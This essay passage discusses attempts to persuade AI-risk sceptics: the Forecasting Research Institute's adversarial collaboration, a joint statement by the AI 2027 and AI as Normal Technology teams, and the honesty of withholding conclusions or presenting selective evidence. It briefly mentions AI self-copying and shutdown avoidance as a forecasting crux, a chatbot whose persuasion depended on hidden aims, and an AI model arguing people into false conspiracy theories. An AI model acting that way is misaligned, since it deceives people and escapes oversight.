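The best-measured attempt to argue with sceptics about AI is discouraging. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and talking to each other. They disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

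The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the worried group moved. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the obstacle.

They also searched for events by 2030 that would change their minds, scoring each by how much its outcome could be expected to shift their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would close only about 5% of the gap. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were not strong tests.

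Unlike capability sceptics, these sceptics expected AI to become very capable but doubted the predicted consequences. Their median forecast gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%. They also could not run a test during the project to settle a question about 2100, whereas the columnist and her reader could have their results within weeks. One finding does fit the columnist's case: the sceptics were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their views.

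In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of what two teams with opposed, widely read forecasts agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect its effects to spread gradually, as those of electricity did. At a two-day workshop, members of both teams had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

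The statement lists 11 points of agreement. Both teams thought that AI might soon match or beat experts on most existing tests, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They disagreed about how much we can learn about real work from the test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor said their view will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything people can do is developed and deployed within a decade.

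The two teams gained a clearer idea of where they differed, but the statement doesn't report that anyone changed their views. Its footnotes do show that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back their median dates for such a system by two to four years since April, but they attribute this to events and to improvements in their model.

Agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast right, either. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year later, OpenAI published its solutions to more than 100 open problems in mathematics. If the columnist and her reader find something they both believe about agents, they should still test it.

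They should also be careful about what they infer from who wins. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI so little chance of winning a mathematical gold medal. Across four measures of AI progress, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while experts gave 24.6%. But across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy on those questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks. If the columnist is wrong about auditors, that is little reason to dismiss her views on AI and unemployment in 2040.

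### Is it honest to hold back a conclusion?

The reader has good reason to show the columnist the results before he says what he makes of them. She can judge evidence for herself, and letting her do so treats her as a colleague. He also learns more from her agreement if she hasn't heard his interpretation, because otherwise she may simply be following it. Scientists and doctors sometimes ask for a colleague's opinion before giving their own for the same reason.

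This argument supports holding back a conclusion openly. He can write, "I have a view about these, but I'd like to hear yours first. I'll tell you mine whenever you ask." She then knows that he has a view and that she can ask for it. The argument doesn't support letting her think he is neutral so that she will read less critically. She uses what she knows about a writer's aims to decide how carefully to check his claims. If he hides his aims to stop her checking, he is bypassing the judgement he claims to respect. The chatbot that lost about half its effect when people could read its instructions may have relied partly on people not knowing its aim.

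Selective evidence can mislead her even more. Suppose managers accepted 35 of his 50 jobs and rejected 15, and he sends her only the records of the 35. Every record is genuine and he states no conclusion, but she will probably still conclude that agents hardly ever fail. She may be more confident in that belief because she thinks she worked it out herself. He would have deceived her without giving her a false statement she could check.

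Leading questions work in a similar way. He might ask whether the job took an employee a day, whether the manager accepted the result, and whether an agent that does this has therefore done a day's professional work. She supplies every answer, but he has chosen questions that lead to his conclusion and leave out the 15 failures. The young Franklin used this kind of questioning to win arguments he didn't deserve to win. Asking her what result would change her mind is different, because he doesn't know the answer and has agreed to act on it.

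In his Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander calls a method of winning a dispute a symmetric weapon if it works equally well for either side. Violence is one, since bad people can punch as hard as good people. So are rhetoric and moving documentaries, because a tobacco company can pay for as good a film as a health agency can. Logical debate is an asymmetric weapon. In good conditions it works better for whoever is right, because that side can produce stronger evidence. He argues that people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence.

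Hiding a conclusion is symmetric by this standard, because someone selling a useless agent can do it as easily as someone selling a good one. Leaving out failures may be worse, since it helps most when there are many failures to leave out. A fair test on jobs the columnist chose is asymmetric because an agent that can do the work is more likely to pass than one that can't.

Alexander limits his claim about debate to conditions in which people are charitable, intelligent and wise. The limit matters because Costello and colleagues' AI model argued people into false conspiracy theories almost as well as out of them. Arguing with facts therefore needs rules to make it favour the truth, such as checking each claim and reporting any that fail.

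Symmetric methods aren't all dishonest, either. Clear prose and good manners help anyone who uses them, whether right or wrong, and they deceive nobody. Alexander accepts using symmetric weapons when the other side will, though not as a long-term solution. His distinction shows which methods are likely to help the truth win, but a method's honesty also depends on what it leads the other person to believe. The columnist's reader can write pleasantly and let her look at the results first. If she asks what he thinks before she has looked, he should tell her.
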